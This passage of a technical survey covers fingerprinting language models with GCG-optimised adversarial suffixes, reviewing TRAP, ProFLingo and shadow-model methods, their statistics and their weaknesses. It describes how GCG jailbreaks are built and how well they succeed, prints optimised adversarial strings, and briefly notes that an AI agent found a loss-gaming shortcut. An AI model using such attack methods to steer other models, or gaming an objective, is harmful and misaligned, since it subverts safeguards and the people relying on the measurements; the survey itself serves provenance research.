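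However, a suffix with a lower loss is not necessarily a better fingerprint. Because the suffix was longer than the target, it could in principle always contain an instruction to repeat the target, followed by the target itself. One of the agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found this strategy. Such a suffix would score very well on loss but be useless for identification, since almost any chat model would comply. A fingerprint also needs to fail on other models, and none of these comparisons measures how often a suffix does.

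It is less clear how well GCG works on large models. Tan and colleagues report that the jailbreak success rate fell from 62.6 per cent on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 39.9 per cent on a Llama model with one billion, and to 4.0 per cent on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They attribute the decline to size, arguing that a larger model's loss is harder to minimise. But the three models come from different developers and differ in their safety training. The search was also limited to 200 steps of 100 candidates each, or 20,000 evaluations, less than a tenth of the original budget, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model resists GCG or just needs a longer search.

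GPT-OSS-20B also differs from the other two in that it writes out its reasoning before it answers. GCG raises the probability of tokens that come directly after the prompt. In a reasoning model, those tokens belong to the reasoning, and the answer may come hundreds of tokens later, after text that varies from one run to the next. A suffix that forces the model to write a chosen number first may therefore not affect the number the user sees.

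Hofer and colleagues found that GCG performed poorly even on small models. On Qwen3-4B, it succeeded in 24.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 45.2 per cent for TAP, a method in which a second language model writes and revises the attack in ordinary language, without access to the target's weights. They attribute GCG's result to its unstable search under a reasonable computing budget. TAP's higher success rate is a weaker reason to prefer it for an examiner testing a model's origin than for an attacker, because TAP produces readable commands, which other models may follow just as well.

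## TRAP, 2024: a suffix that makes one model produce a chosen number

In February 2024 Gubri and colleagues published TRAP (Targeted Random Adversarial Prompt), a method that uses GCG to identify a model rather than to jailbreak it. The examiner asks a model for a random number and adds a suffix that makes the reference model answer with a number the examiner drew in advance. Other models should give different numbers.

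### The prompt and its target

The prompt consists of the instruction "Write a random string composed of 4 digits", a request to reply with the string alone, and then the suffix. The search optimises the suffix for a target sentence that begins "Sure, here is a random string of 4 digits:" and ends with the chosen number. This opening is carried over from jailbreaking and contradicts the request to give only the digits, but it does little harm because Gubri and colleagues look for an unbroken run of digits in the answer and ignore the words around it. For four-digit numbers, the suffixes for Guanaco-7B ended with an average loss of 0.155, more than twice the 0.069 for Llama-2-7B-chat, yet Guanaco-7B gave the right number every time. Presumably the extra loss came from the words rather than the digits.

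If another model's answer has nothing to do with the target, the chance of a match is 10⁻ᴺ for a string of *N* digits, so one in 1,000 for three digits and one in 10,000 for four. This is true even though language models are poor at inventing random numbers. Suppose a model gives each string *y* with probability *q*(*y*). The examiner draws the target uniformly from all 10ᴺ strings, so the chance of a match is

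Σ *q*(*y*) × 10⁻ᴺ = 10⁻ᴺ,

whatever the model's habits are. It does depend on a genuinely random draw. Had the examiner picked 1234, a trigger with no working suffix at all would have "identified" several LLaMA derivatives that always give that number. One draw in 10,000 lands on 1234 by chance, so it makes sense to discard known favourites and draw again.

Here is one of the published suffixes, which makes Llama-2-7B-chat answer 627:

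`commonly words equilibrium rand below intro.] czerwca wx brotikz [-ulla interpre Kentucky(('(({subplot`

### Keeping the suffix specific to one model

TRAP reuses the code and most of the settings of Zou and colleagues, including 20-token suffixes and 512 candidates per step. The target, the number of models, the length of the search and the tokens it may use differ from those in their method for transferable jailbreaks.

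A TRAP suffix has to make the model produce one exact number, not just any compliant answer. Gubri and colleagues optimise each suffix for one prompt on one model, and the search neither rewards nor penalises a suffix for working on other models. Lukas and colleagues' method for image classifiers does penalise success on unrelated models, whereas TRAP relies on the arbitrary choice of target to make such success unlikely.

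The search runs for 1,500 steps instead of the original 500, because Gubri and colleagues found that more steps gave more reliable suffixes. It continues after a suffix first works, and they keep the suffix with the lowest loss from the whole run. On average, this suffix appeared between steps 1,172 and 1,261. With 512 candidates per step, one suffix requires 768,000 loss evaluations, and a set of 100 requires 76.8 million. The long run probably also makes suffixes more specific to the target model, because overfitting reduces transfer to other models.

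The fourth change, a filter on tokens, was necessary because the easiest way to make a model output 314 is to write 314 in the prompt. When Gubri and colleagues ran GCG as published, the suffixes contained the target as digits, as a partial number word ("thirty-one"), as a Roman numeral or in another language ("quatorze"). One suffix for the target 4713 contained both "forty seven" and "XIII". Any model that can interpret English and Roman numerals could use such a hint, so the suffix would not identify a particular model.

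TRAP used a list of 445 words that can express a number and barred the matching tokens at every step of the suffix search. The list contains digits, number words, ordinals, days and months, with French, Spanish, Italian, German and Portuguese versions of the numbers, days and months. It also has prefixes such as "tetra" and less obvious entries such as "triangle", "twins" and "octopus". This removed 432 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, and a further rule allowed only plain ASCII characters. For suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-chat, the filter cut the false positive rate from 3.82 to 0.13 per cent.

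The filter works on single tokens, so the search could apparently still assemble number words from smaller pieces. Among the 30 suffixes that Gubri and colleagues reproduce, the one for 9275 contains "nineth", the one for 8152 "eighht" and the one for 6185 "sechs", German for "six". The filter's list also left out Polish and Dutch. "Czerwca", in the suffix for 627 above, is Polish for "of June", the sixth month. The suffix for 441 contains "kwietnia" ("of April"), and the one for 224 contains "tweede", Dutch for "second".

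All six hints point to the first digit of the target. A model that decoded the hint would still have to guess the other digits, so with a four-digit target its chance of a match would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. That risk is tolerable, and the models that Gubri and colleagues tested seldom gave the target. But those models date from 2023, and a more capable one may be better at decoding garbled hints, so anyone who uses such suffixes today would need to measure false positives again on current models.

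### Results on ten models

Gubri and colleagues made 100 suffixes for each combination of three reference models and three lengths, and collected ten answers per suffix. In the released code, the five-digit targets for the reported results come from a different random seed than the targets used to choose the settings, which guards against tuning the settings to the test targets.

The table combines the paper's summary with the detailed matrix of match rates on ten models. The last column gives the highest rate on any model other than the reference model.

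| Reference model | Digits | True positive rate (%) | Reported false positive rate (%) | Highest rate on another model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 3 | 99.3 | 0.83 | 2.1 (Guanaco-7B) |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 4 | 95.2 | 0.20 | 1.0 (Guanaco-7B) |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 5 | 76.8 | 0.001 | 0.0 |
| Guanaco-7B | 3 | 100 | 0.81 | 0.1 (GPT-4 and Claude Instant 1.2) |
| Guanaco-7B | 4 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
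| Guanaco-7B | 5 | 96.0 | 0.001 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3 | 96.0 | 0.10 | 4.0 (Guanaco-7B) |
| Vicuna-7B | 4 | 97.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5 | 75.5 | 0.001 | 0.1 (Claude 2.1) |

The true positive rates exclude answers that contain no number of the right length. Counting those answers as misses lowers the rates only slightly. For Llama-2-7B-chat at four digits, the rate falls from 95.2 to 94.0 per cent. The rates also cover all 100 suffixes, including those that work poorly. An owner with access to the reference model can test the suffixes first and keep only those that work every time, so in practice the rate on an unaltered copy should be higher.

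Five-digit strings are much harder to produce than four-digit ones. If each digit is independently correct with the same probability, the 95.2 per cent success rate for four digits implies 98.8 per cent per digit and 94 per cent for five digits. The actual five-digit rate was 76.8 per cent, and Vicuna-7B shows a similar drop. The search used 20 tokens and 1,500 steps for both lengths, and the average loss on Llama-2-7B-chat was twice as high for five digits. A longer suffix or search might close the gap, but would take more computation.

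With four-digit targets, the suffixes rarely worked on other models. Three sets of suffixes were each tried on nine other models, and 25 of the 27 combinations produced no match in 1,000 answers. Claude 2.1 gave the target of a Llama suffix once. Guanaco-7B gave the target of a Llama-2-7B-chat suffix in 1.0 per cent of its answers, which accounts for nearly all the false positives.

The reported 0.20 per cent does not show this concentration because it equals the average over the five other open models, four of which never matched. The 0.13 per cent in the filter experiment is probably an average over a different group. An examiner tests one suspect model, and if that model is Guanaco-7B, the risk of a false match is five times the published rate. Two of the other summary figures seem to have been swapped. At three digits, the matrix shows almost no matches for suffixes made on Guanaco-7B,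 while suffixes made on Vicuna-7B matched 4 per cent of Guanaco-7B's answers. The 0.81 per cent listed for Guanaco-7B therefore appears to belong to Vicuna-7B.

All the larger cases of transfer were to Guanaco-7B. It also produced the chosen number more reliably than the other two models when each was given its own suffixes, so it may just be easy to steer. Meade and colleagues similarly found that jailbreak suffixes they optimised only on Vicuna models also worked on Guanaco-7B.

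The zeros in the matrix may rule out only true rates above about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The 1,000 answers come from just 100 suffixes, and a suffix that works once on another model may well work there every time, which would make the effective sample 100. If all 1,000 answers were independent, the upper limit would be about 0.3 per cent. The 0.001 per cent at five digits is a theoretical rate, because Gubri and colleagues report either the rate they observed or the theoretical 10⁻ᴺ for N digits, whichever is larger. A few thousand answers are too few to measure a rate of one in 100,000.

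All six open models in the matrix come from Meta's first two generations of LLaMA, and the other four are commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This makes the test demanding in one respect, because related models are the most likely to share a weakness. However, the matrix includes no independently trained open model, such as one from Mistral or Alibaba, and an examiner would often need to rule out such a model.

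TRAP identified all three reference models better than perplexity did, except that perplexity had a marginal advantage for Vicuna-7B with three-digit numbers when the prompts asked for a Wikipedia-style introduction. TRAP also needs far less text, with answers of 3 to 18 tokens compared with 150 for the perplexity method (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024, *TRAP Source Code*). The effort is in making the suffixes, which requires a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory for a model with 7 billion parameters.

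### One suffix for two models

Gubri and colleagues also optimised four-digit suffixes jointly on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, which share a vocabulary. Vicuna-7B gave the target number in 84.8 per cent of its answers and Guanaco-7B in 81.8 per cent. These rates were 12 and 18 percentage points lower, respectively, than with suffixes made for one model.

None of the other eight models ever produced the target number, not even the larger Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B. Adding a second model to the search therefore made the suffix work on that model but did not help it transfer to others. Jailbreaks optimised on several models did transfer, and the difference is most likely due to the arbitrary target.

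An examiner could use such a suffix to check for several models with one query, although a match would not show which of them is behind the service. The experiment also hints at a way to detect derivatives, since a 20-token suffix can evidently control both Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, which are fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The test included no third model derived from that LLaMA, so it could not show whether the same suffix would work on one.

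### Sampling settings and system prompts

The operator of a service sets the temperature and often top-p, which limits the random draw to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. Gubri and colleagues made their suffixes for Llama-2-7B-chat with its default temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9 in mind, then varied both settings.

At temperatures below 1, where most services operate, the model still gave the four-digit target at least 81 per cent of the time. Detection was less reliable at higher temperatures, but an operator who raised the temperature to avoid detection would also make the model less useful. At a temperature of 2, the model failed to produce a valid four-digit number in 35.2 per cent of its answers. The match rate stayed at or above 90 per cent when top-p was varied between 0.5 and 1.

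System prompts were a bigger problem. Gubri and colleagues compared Llama 2's default system prompt with eight others, including a tax assistant, a hiking guide and a tool for converting lists to the JSON data format. Detection worked fairly well under some and failed under others. According to the project's own notes, TRAP "is not robust to some system prompts".

Some of these prompts include instructions to refuse unrelated questions. The tax assistant is limited to United States taxes, and the Xbox support agent to Xbox support. A model that follows such an instruction will decline to give a random number, with or without a suffix. The Shakespearean assistant's prompt has no such rule, but it still puts several sentences before the trigger. Those sentences were not part of the search, so the suffix may not work after them. The long search that probably makes a suffix specific to one model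 may also make it specific to one system prompt.

An examiner can deal with refusals by choosing an instruction that suits the product, such as asking a tax assistant for a sample reference number, and optimising the suffix for that instruction. The obvious remedy for the second kind of failure is to sum the loss over several system prompts during the search, much as Zou and colleagues summed it over requests. Gubri and colleagues did neither and left the problem open.

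TRAP also assumes that the service passes the user's message to the model unchanged, as chat products usually do. A product that rewrites questions or inserts search results into them alters the trigger, and the paper's experiments do not cover this. An operator can also refuse strings that look like gibberish, for instance with a perplexity filter.

### How much a match proves

A true positive rate of 95 per cent does not mean that a match is 95 per cent certain to be right. That depends on how likely it was beforehand that the service runs the reference model. In terms of odds,

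odds after a match = odds before × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate).

TRAP's headline rates for Llama-2-7B-chat with four-digit numbers are a true positive rate of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent, so one match multiplies the odds that the model is Llama-2-7B-chat by 475. If the examiner starts with a probability of 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99, a match raises the odds to 475 to 99, a probability of about 83 per cent.

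In a survey of 10,000 services, 100 of which run the model, a single trigger would detect 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 20 of the other 9,900. Of the 115 services flagged, 83 per cent would run the model. A flag would therefore justify further investigation but not a public accusation.

The false positive rate matters more here than the true positive rate. Without the number filter, the false positive rate is 3.82 per cent, so a match would multiply the odds by only 25 and raise the probability from 1 to 20 per cent. At the 1.0 per cent measured on Guanaco-7B, a match would multiply the odds by 95 and raise the probability to 49 per cent. By contrast, if an unfamiliar system prompt cut the true positive rate from 95 to 50 per cent, a match would still multiply the odds by 250.

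A second match, from a different suffix with a different target, would multiply the odds by 475 again if the two matches were independent. The odds would then be 225,625 to 99, a probability of more than 99.9 per cent.

This independence is doubtful. The false positives at four digits came almost entirely from one model, Guanaco-7B, and if it is susceptible to one Llama suffix, it is more likely than other models to be susceptible to the next. Hints left in the suffixes would have a similar effect, because a model that can decode one can probably decode others. Suppose, for illustration, that an unrelated model that has matched once has a 20 per cent chance of matching again. The second match then multiplies the odds by less than 5, and the probability rises from 83 to about 96 per cent.

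Sending the same trigger twice is even worse. The 1.0 per cent on Guanaco-7B is ten answers in 1,000, which a single suffix would produce if it worked all ten times. The matrix doesn't show whether this happened. If it did, an examiner who repeated that trigger would get ten matches in a row from the wrong model. Extra queries should therefore use new suffixes and new targets, and the examiner should test them all on the open models most similar to the reference model before relying on them.

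A miss is much weaker evidence than a match. Under the experiment's conditions, the reference model misses 5 per cent of the time, so a miss should divide the odds by about 20. If the unknown system prompt has reduced the match rate to 50 per cent, a miss only halves them. If the model missed because it refused to answer, the miss is almost no evidence at all.

Using several suffixes with a low threshold helps with this. Suppose a tester tries ten different suffixes and declares a match if at least two succeed. Even with a match rate of 50 per cent per suffix, the reference model would pass 99 per cent of the time, while an unrelated model with a 0.2 per cent chance on each suffix would pass about once in 5,600 tests. Both figures again assume that the results are independent. That assumption can fail for the reference model too, since a system prompt that makes the model refuse one request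 for a random number will make it refuse all ten.

### A test for one exact model

TRAP tests whether two models are exactly the same. Gubri and colleagues describe it as robust to minor changes that do not significantly alter how the model functions, but they tested only changes to sampling settings and system prompts, not to the weights. Their opening example, the Mistral model leaked in January 2024, was a quantised copy, but they did not test quantisation.

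None of the ten models was fine-tuned from one of the three reference models, so the results do not show directly how fine-tuning affects a suffix. The closest evidence comes from Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, which were both fine-tuned from the same LLaMA weights. With four-digit targets, neither model ever produced the target of a suffix made for the other. This is a strong result for an exact identity test, because it separates two models that differ only in their fine-tuning. It also suggests that a developer could defeat the test by fine-tuning the model, perhaps without intending to.

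Later researchers have nevertheless used TRAP as a baseline for detecting derivatives. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, count a fine-tuned or quantised copy that fails to match as a false negative. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) compares TRAP with other methods on 149 models, many of them derivatives. *SRAF* (2025) uses its own GCG suffixes, optimised on a single model, as a stand-in for TRAP, on the grounds that TRAP differs only in its numeric target. Poor results in such comparisons are a fair warning against using TRAP to trace a model's lineage, although it was built for a different task.

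The distinction matters for the licence conditions that Gubri and colleagues want to help enforce. A company that uses an open-weight model in a commercial product has good reason to fine-tune it on its own data first, and the licence still applies to the fine-tuned model.

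## ProFLingo, 2024: recognising models fine-tuned from a known one

ProFLingo is a method for recognising fine-tuned versions of a known model. Jin and colleagues at Virginia Tech released it in May 2024, three months after TRAP, and last revised the paper that September. Some measurements differ between versions. Jin and colleagues assume that a company fine-tunes an open-weight model, sells access to the result and claims to have trained it from scratch. Someone testing that claim has only black-box access to the company's service.

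### An easy question with a wrong answer

Each trigger consists of a question that any competent model can answer, such as where the sun rises, and an optimised 32-token prefix. The prefix makes the reference model answer that the sun rises in the north. A fine-tuned copy should often repeat this mistake, while an unrelated model should answer "east". Jin and colleagues wrote 50 questions, each paired with a wrong answer, and made a prefix for each. They then compared how often the suspect model and unrelated models gave the wrong answers.

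A wrong answer is in one respect a weaker target than TRAP's random number, which an unrelated model seldom gives by chance. Asked where the sun rises, a model that answers wrongly may well say north, because there are only a few directions to choose from. The chance of a false match therefore varies by question, and the examiner has to measure it on unrelated models.

In the main tests, people judged whether each reply began with the wrong answer or something equivalent. "North" counted as a match, but a reply that the sun rises "over the Atlantic Ocean to the north" did not. If a model sampled randomly by default, the team tried each trigger three times and counted at least one success as a match. A trigger that works in 10 per cent of attempts would pass 27 per cent of the time, so the comparison is only fair if unrelated models that sample also get three tries.

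### Searching for the prefix

Derivatives often come with their own prompt templates. To avoid dependence on any one of them, the search adds up the loss over a set of templates *H*:

*L*(*r*) = −Σ_{h∈H} log *p*(*t* | *h*[*r* + *s* + *q*]).

In this formula, *r* is the prefix, *s* the words "simply answer:", *q* the question and *t* the wrong answer. *h*[…] is the full text the model receives, with the user's message inside template *h*. Jin and colleagues used two templates. If a prefix gives the target a probability of 0.9 in one template and 0.01 in the other, its loss is 4.71. A prefix that reaches 0.5 in both has a loss of 1.39, so the search ranks it higher.

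On the original Llama-2-7b, the triggers had match rates of 0.92 to 0.98 under six templates, including four not used in the search. Triggers made on a single template with ARCA, an older search method, scored 0.94 under a similar template but only 0.54 under the worst of the others. Jin and colleagues conclude that a fingerprint needs at least two templates. This is plausible, but ARCA also searches differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second template. The templates were general-purpose chat formats, which makes this an easier test than the restrictive system prompts that caused problems for TRAP.

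Like TRAP, ProFLingo has to keep hints at the answer out of the optimised text, and it does so with two constraints. The search may use only tokens that represent parts of words, and the prefix may not contain the target's keyword, which is "north" in the example. A further technical condition requires the prefix to turn back into the same tokens after conversion to text. Jin and colleagues give this prefix for Llama-2-7b and the question about the sun:

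`igoavenquestcionesTasksINDusztusrequesttotDEFResponsecolonANelnorteRepTrueWhereDIRtokenTheSurYouWriteLinealignigeAlSRahrenENDExpressatives`

They acknowledge that part of it resembles "north" but think too little meaning remains to mislead other models. The resemblance is closer than they suggest, because "el norte" is Spanish for "the north". The filter checked only for the English keyword, just as TRAP's filter missed number words in Polish and Dutch.

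The search starts from random tokens and runs for 256 rounds. In each round it uses the gradient, as GCG does, to find 128 promising tokens for each of the 32 positions. It then draws 16 of them per position and tests the resulting 512 swaps. GCG would make only the best swap, but ProFLingo then adds the best remaining swap at another position, and continues until a swap makes the loss rise. It undoes that last swap and begins the next round.

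Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 3.0 and the best swap lowers it to 2.4. Adding a second swap lowers it to 2.1, but adding a third raises it to 2.3. The search drops the third swap and starts the next round from 2.1, whereas GCG would start from 2.4. Checking the loss after each addition detects swaps that interfere with each other. It also prevents the loss from rising between rounds, which can happen in GCG.

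Generating one trigger took about 1.5 hours on a single Nvidia A10G graphics card, so a set of 50 takes about 75 GPU-hours. Jin and colleagues report 2.5 hours per trigger for GCG and 3 hours for ARCA. They consider the time acceptable because the owner generates the triggers only once and checking a suspect model is quick.

### Results on published derivatives

Jin and colleagues tested eight popular derivatives of Llama-2-7b, eight unrelated models, and two models they classed as related to Llama-2-7b but not fine-tuned from it. They also made triggers with GCG, using the same two templates but without the constraints on meaning. The table gives match rates from the revised version.

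| Suspect model | Relation to Llama-2-7b | ProFLingo | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | derivative | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Meditron-7B | derivative | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| ELYZA-japanese-Llama-2-7b-instruct | derivative | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Llama-2-7b-ft-instruct-es | derivative | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Asclepius-Llama2-7B | derivative | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Llama2-Chinese-7b-Chat | derivative | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Orca-2-7b | derivative | 0.36 | 0.20 |
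| Llama-2-7b-chat | derivative | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Llama-2-13b | classed as related | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| CodeLlama-7b-Instruct | classed as related | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Eight other models | unrelated | 0.00–0.04 | 0.04–0.16 |

The lowest match rate among the derivatives was more than four times the highest among the unrelated models. (The first version of the paper reported match rates of 0.12 to 0.58 for the derivatives.) This test was broader than TRAP's because the unrelated group included independently trained open models such as Falcon, Yi and Google's Gemma.

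The two kinds of trigger worked about equally well on derivatives, with averages of 0.40 for ProFLingo and 0.38 for GCG. But on unrelated models, GCG's triggers matched three times as often, at 7.5 per cent against 2.5 per cent. Microsoft's Phi-2 gave the target for 16 per cent of GCG's triggers and 2 per cent of ProFLingo's. The constraints on meaning probably explain most of the difference, though the search procedure also changed.

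Derivatives of Mistral-7B-v0.1 had lower match rates, from 0.14 to 0.32, but no unrelated model exceeded 0.04. Starling-LM-7B-alpha scored 0.20 even though it is a second-generation derivative, fine-tuned from OpenChat 3.5, which was itself fine-tuned from Mistral-7B-v0.1.

In both families, the developer's own chat model scored lowest. Jin and colleagues suggest that Meta and Mistral had the resources for much more intensive fine-tuning than the community developers. An examiner who suspects that a product descends from an official chat model could therefore make triggers directly on that model, whose weights are also public.

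The scores for Orca-2-7b and Mistral-7B-OpenOrca depended on an instruction the team added to give only the answer, because both models tend to reason step by step first. Many newer models also reason before answering, and an examiner testing a commercial service cannot be sure that such an instruction will stop them.

### How fine-tuning weakens the triggers

To measure the effect of fine-tuning, Jin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b on 240,000 samples from OpenHermes-2.5, a public collection of instructions and answers, and tested it at intervals. They used QLoRA, which trains a small set of weights added to a quantised model, and applied it to as many layers as possible. They chose a high learning rate to change the model strongly.

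The match rate fell steeply at first. It dropped from 1.0 to 0.72 after 40 samples in the first version of the paper, and from 0.96 to 0.62 after 800 samples in the revised version. The decline slowed after about 40,000 samples, and the lowest value in the run was 0.24.

Fine-tuning on forty samples can't add much knowledge to a model, so the first drop probably comes from a change in how the model begins its answers. The slow decline afterwards suggests that triggers differ greatly in robustness. An owner could fine-tune a copy of the model and discard the triggers that fail early, or include derivatives of the model in the search for triggers, as later methods do.

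Jin and colleagues conclude that removing the fingerprint would take extensive fine-tuning and considerable computing power. However, Llama-2-7b-chat scored 0.18, so 0.24 is not a lower limit. The 0.24 also comes from a cruder measurement, in which software checked only whether the keyword appeared in the first sentence. The reply about the Atlantic Ocean would have counted as a match, so comparing 0.24 with the 0.04 that human judges found for unrelated models somewhat favours the method. The fine-tuning data was also not chosen to remove the triggers, as an operator's might be.

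### Descent or similar training

Mistral-7B-v0.2 gave the wrong answer to 70 per cent of the triggers made for v0.1, more than twice the rate of any known derivative. Jin and colleagues class it as related, meaning that the owner of v0.1 trained it under similar settings or on similar data but did not fine-tune it from v0.1. If they are right, the highest score in the Mistral test is a false positive for descent from v0.1.

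Mistral's documentation does not settle whether v0.2 inherited v0.1's weights. Mistral AI's model card *Mistral 7B* (2023) describes v0.2 as an update to the company's first open model. Another Mistral AI card, *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0-2*, lists three changes from v0.1: a longer context window, a new setting for encoding the positions of tokens, and the removal of a limit on how far back the attention mechanism looks. A developer can make all three changes to an existing model and then continue training it. If Mistral did so, v0.2 inherited v0.1's weights and the 0.70 is a correct detection. In that case, v0.2 would also be expected to score higher than the other derivatives, because it is a base model and, unlike them, was not trained to follow instructions.

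Since the weights of both models are public, comparing them directly could settle the question. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that simulates many copies of one model's weights, all equally likely if the two models were independent. It then checks whether the real pair is more similar than the simulated ones. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the test gave extremely small *p*-values for all 69 non-independent pairs. It also confirmed that the leaked miqu-1-70b descends from Llama 2, as Mistral's chief executive had said.

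Llama-2-13b is a clearer example of a model that matches Llama-2-7b's fingerprint without being derived from it. It is nearly twice the size of Llama-2-7b, and Meta trained both from scratch. It gave the target for five of the 50 ProFLingo triggers, more than any unrelated model did. With GCG's triggers, it gave the target for 17, more than three of the eight true derivatives did. Similar training can evidently produce matches, and ProFLingo's constraints reduce this effect without removing it. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), which compares weights, also treats such models separately. It puts pairs from the same series, which share an architecture and training pipeline but differ in size, in a different test group from pairs across families.

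Jin and colleagues argue that these cases do not matter in practice because only the original model's owner could train a model that similar. This is reasonable for an owner enforcing a licence, since either model would be its own. The argument is less useful to a journalist who wants to know exactly which model a product uses. It is also weaker if a developer publishes its training data and code, because others can then train a similar model.

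For an examiner tracing lineage, CodeLlama shows the opposite error, a derived model that the test missed. Meta made it by training Llama 2's weights further on more than 500 billion tokens, but it matched only 6 per cent of the triggers in the revised version and 12 per cent in the first. Jin and colleagues class it as a relative instead of a fine-tuned model, noting that training GPT-3 from scratch took only about 300 billion tokens.

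Long further training also makes a model's origin harder to see in its weights. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The instruction-following versions stayed close to their base models, but the Coder and Math versions, which had much more training on specialised text, did not. Reclassifying such models lowers a test's reported error rate but does not help an owner whose licence covers them.

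The first version of the ProFLingo paper also reported a match rate of 0.24 for MiniMA-3B, a distilled model. MiniMA started with some of another model's weights and also learned from its outputs, so this result isn't clear evidence that the triggers survive distillation. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* how they took a version of Llama-2-7B adapted for Chinese and cut it down to about 3 billion parameters by removing layers, attention heads and other parts. They then trained what was left on 126 billion tokens, both to imitate the larger model's probabilities and to predict the text itself.

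MiniMA therefore started from inherited weights, and according to its Hugging Face model card, *MiniMA-3B*, the Llama 2 licence applies. Testing distillation alone would require training a student from random weights on the reference model's answers. White-box methods can already distinguish distillation from inherited weights. The score in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from distilled models in its benchmarks.

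ProFLingo measures how much of the reference model's odd behaviour a suspect model shares. Descent is the usual reason for a high score, but similar training can raise the score and long further training can erase the match. A match also doesn't show which model came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) points out the same limitation in most scores that compare weights, and uses a third model from the family to work out which model descends from the other. Jin and colleagues assume that the open-weight model was public first, so release dates would normally settle the order.

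### How many matches are enough

The first version set the threshold at a match rate of 0.1, which Jin and colleagues called arbitrary. In the revised version, they consider a definitive threshold impractical and highlight any score more than twice the highest among the unrelated models. That highest score was 0.04, so they highlight scores above 0.08, which means at least five matches in 50.

Suppose an unrelated model has a 4 per cent chance of matching each trigger and the matches are independent. The probability of at least *k* matches is

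P(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ_{i=k}^{50} C(50, *i*) × 0.04ⁱ × 0.96⁵⁰⁻ⁱ,

where C(50, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* triggers out of 50. This comes to 4.9 per cent for five or more matches and 1.4 per cent for six or more. It therefore matters whether a score of exactly 0.1, such as Llama-2-13b's, counts as a match. In a survey of 1,000 such unrelated models, a threshold of five would wrongly flag about 49 and a threshold of six about 14. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing lineage from weights, treats a false accusation as worse than a missed detection. That would favour the stricter threshold.

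The assumed 4 per cent may be too high or too low. The unrelated models in the Llama test averaged 2.5 per cent, and at that rate a model would match five or more triggers only 0.8 per cent of the time. But a model that matches two triggers out of 50 could have a true rate as high as 12 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, and at that rate it would match at least five in nearly three-quarters of tests. As with TRAP, matches on the same model are not independent, so high counts are also more common than the formula implies.

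A stricter threshold misses more derivatives. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 matched seven of its 50 triggers. If its true rate is 14 per cent, a test with 50 new triggers would miss it 15 per cent of the time with a threshold of five matches and 28 per cent of the time with a threshold of six. Its seven matches are also not clearly more than the two of Falcon-7B-Instruct, the highest-scoring unrelated model. Fisher's exact test, which compares two such counts, gives a one-sided *p*-value of 0.08. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) includes this kind of comparison in its decision, requiring the suspect to be more similar to the reference model than to each of several control models.

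More triggers would reduce both errors. Again assuming independence, with 200 triggers and a threshold of 20 matches, an unrelated model with a 4 per cent match rate would pass less than once in 1,000 tests, and a derivative with a 14 per cent rate would fail about 4 per cent of the time. Making those triggers would take about 300 GPU-hours. If the triggers worked on more derivatives, a smaller set would separate derivatives from unrelated models equally well.

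## Triggers that survive fine-tuning and merging, 2025 to 2026

ProFLingo's triggers lost much of their effect after a little fine-tuning, probably because the search used only the original weights. An owner who expects fine-tuning can collect some derivatives in advance and look for a trigger that works on all of them. Two groups published such methods in May 2025. A team at Zhejiang University and other institutions called theirs RAP-SM (Robust Adversarial Prompt via Shadow Models) and later revised the paper under the title *SRAF*. *RoFL* (Tsai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined the same idea with a different choice of target. The group had renamed its method RAFP by July 2026.

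### One search on several models

Both methods run GCG on a set *M* that contains the reference model and one or more of its derivatives. The derivatives in the search are called *shadow models*, because they stand in for the unknown derivatives that the examiner will meet later. For a question *x*, an optimised string *s* and a target *y*, the loss is

*L*(*s*) = −Σ_{m∈M} log *p*_m(*y* | *x*, *s*).

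Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, a token swap that helps on the reference model but hurts on a derivative gets a mediocre estimate, and the search tends to pass over it. The remaining swaps rely on features that all the models in the set share. A derivative outside the set probably has these features too.

Unlike Lukas and colleagues' score for image classifiers, the summed loss does not penalise triggers that work on unrelated models, so the owner has to test the triggers on those models afterwards. The computation also grows with the number of models, because every candidate string has to run on each one. In *SRAF*'s best configuration, with two models and two chat templates, a full search of 1,000 steps with 512 candidates per step takes about two million evaluations per trigger.

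RAP-SM used two shadow models and 24 trigger questions, each with a forced answer. After fine-tuning, 11 to 16 of the 24 triggers (46 to 67 per cent) still worked. With so few triggers, a difference of five matches between two models may be due to chance.

The match rate was below 100 per cent even before any modification because, for some questions, the search ran out of steps before it found a string that forced the wrong answer. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for only part of the gap between the final scores and 100 per cent.

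### Wider tests and a pruned shadow model

The revised method averages the loss over several chat templates and several models, and places the optimised tokens in the cells of a table to lower their perplexity. The team also tested it on many more models. The best configuration ran the search on Llama 2 7B and a *pruned* version of it, which other developers had reduced to 2.7 billion parameters by removing parts of the network. The table compares match rates for these triggers with those for triggers optimised on Llama 2 7B alone.

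| Suspect model | Search on one model (%) | Joint search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (reference) | 78 | 98 |
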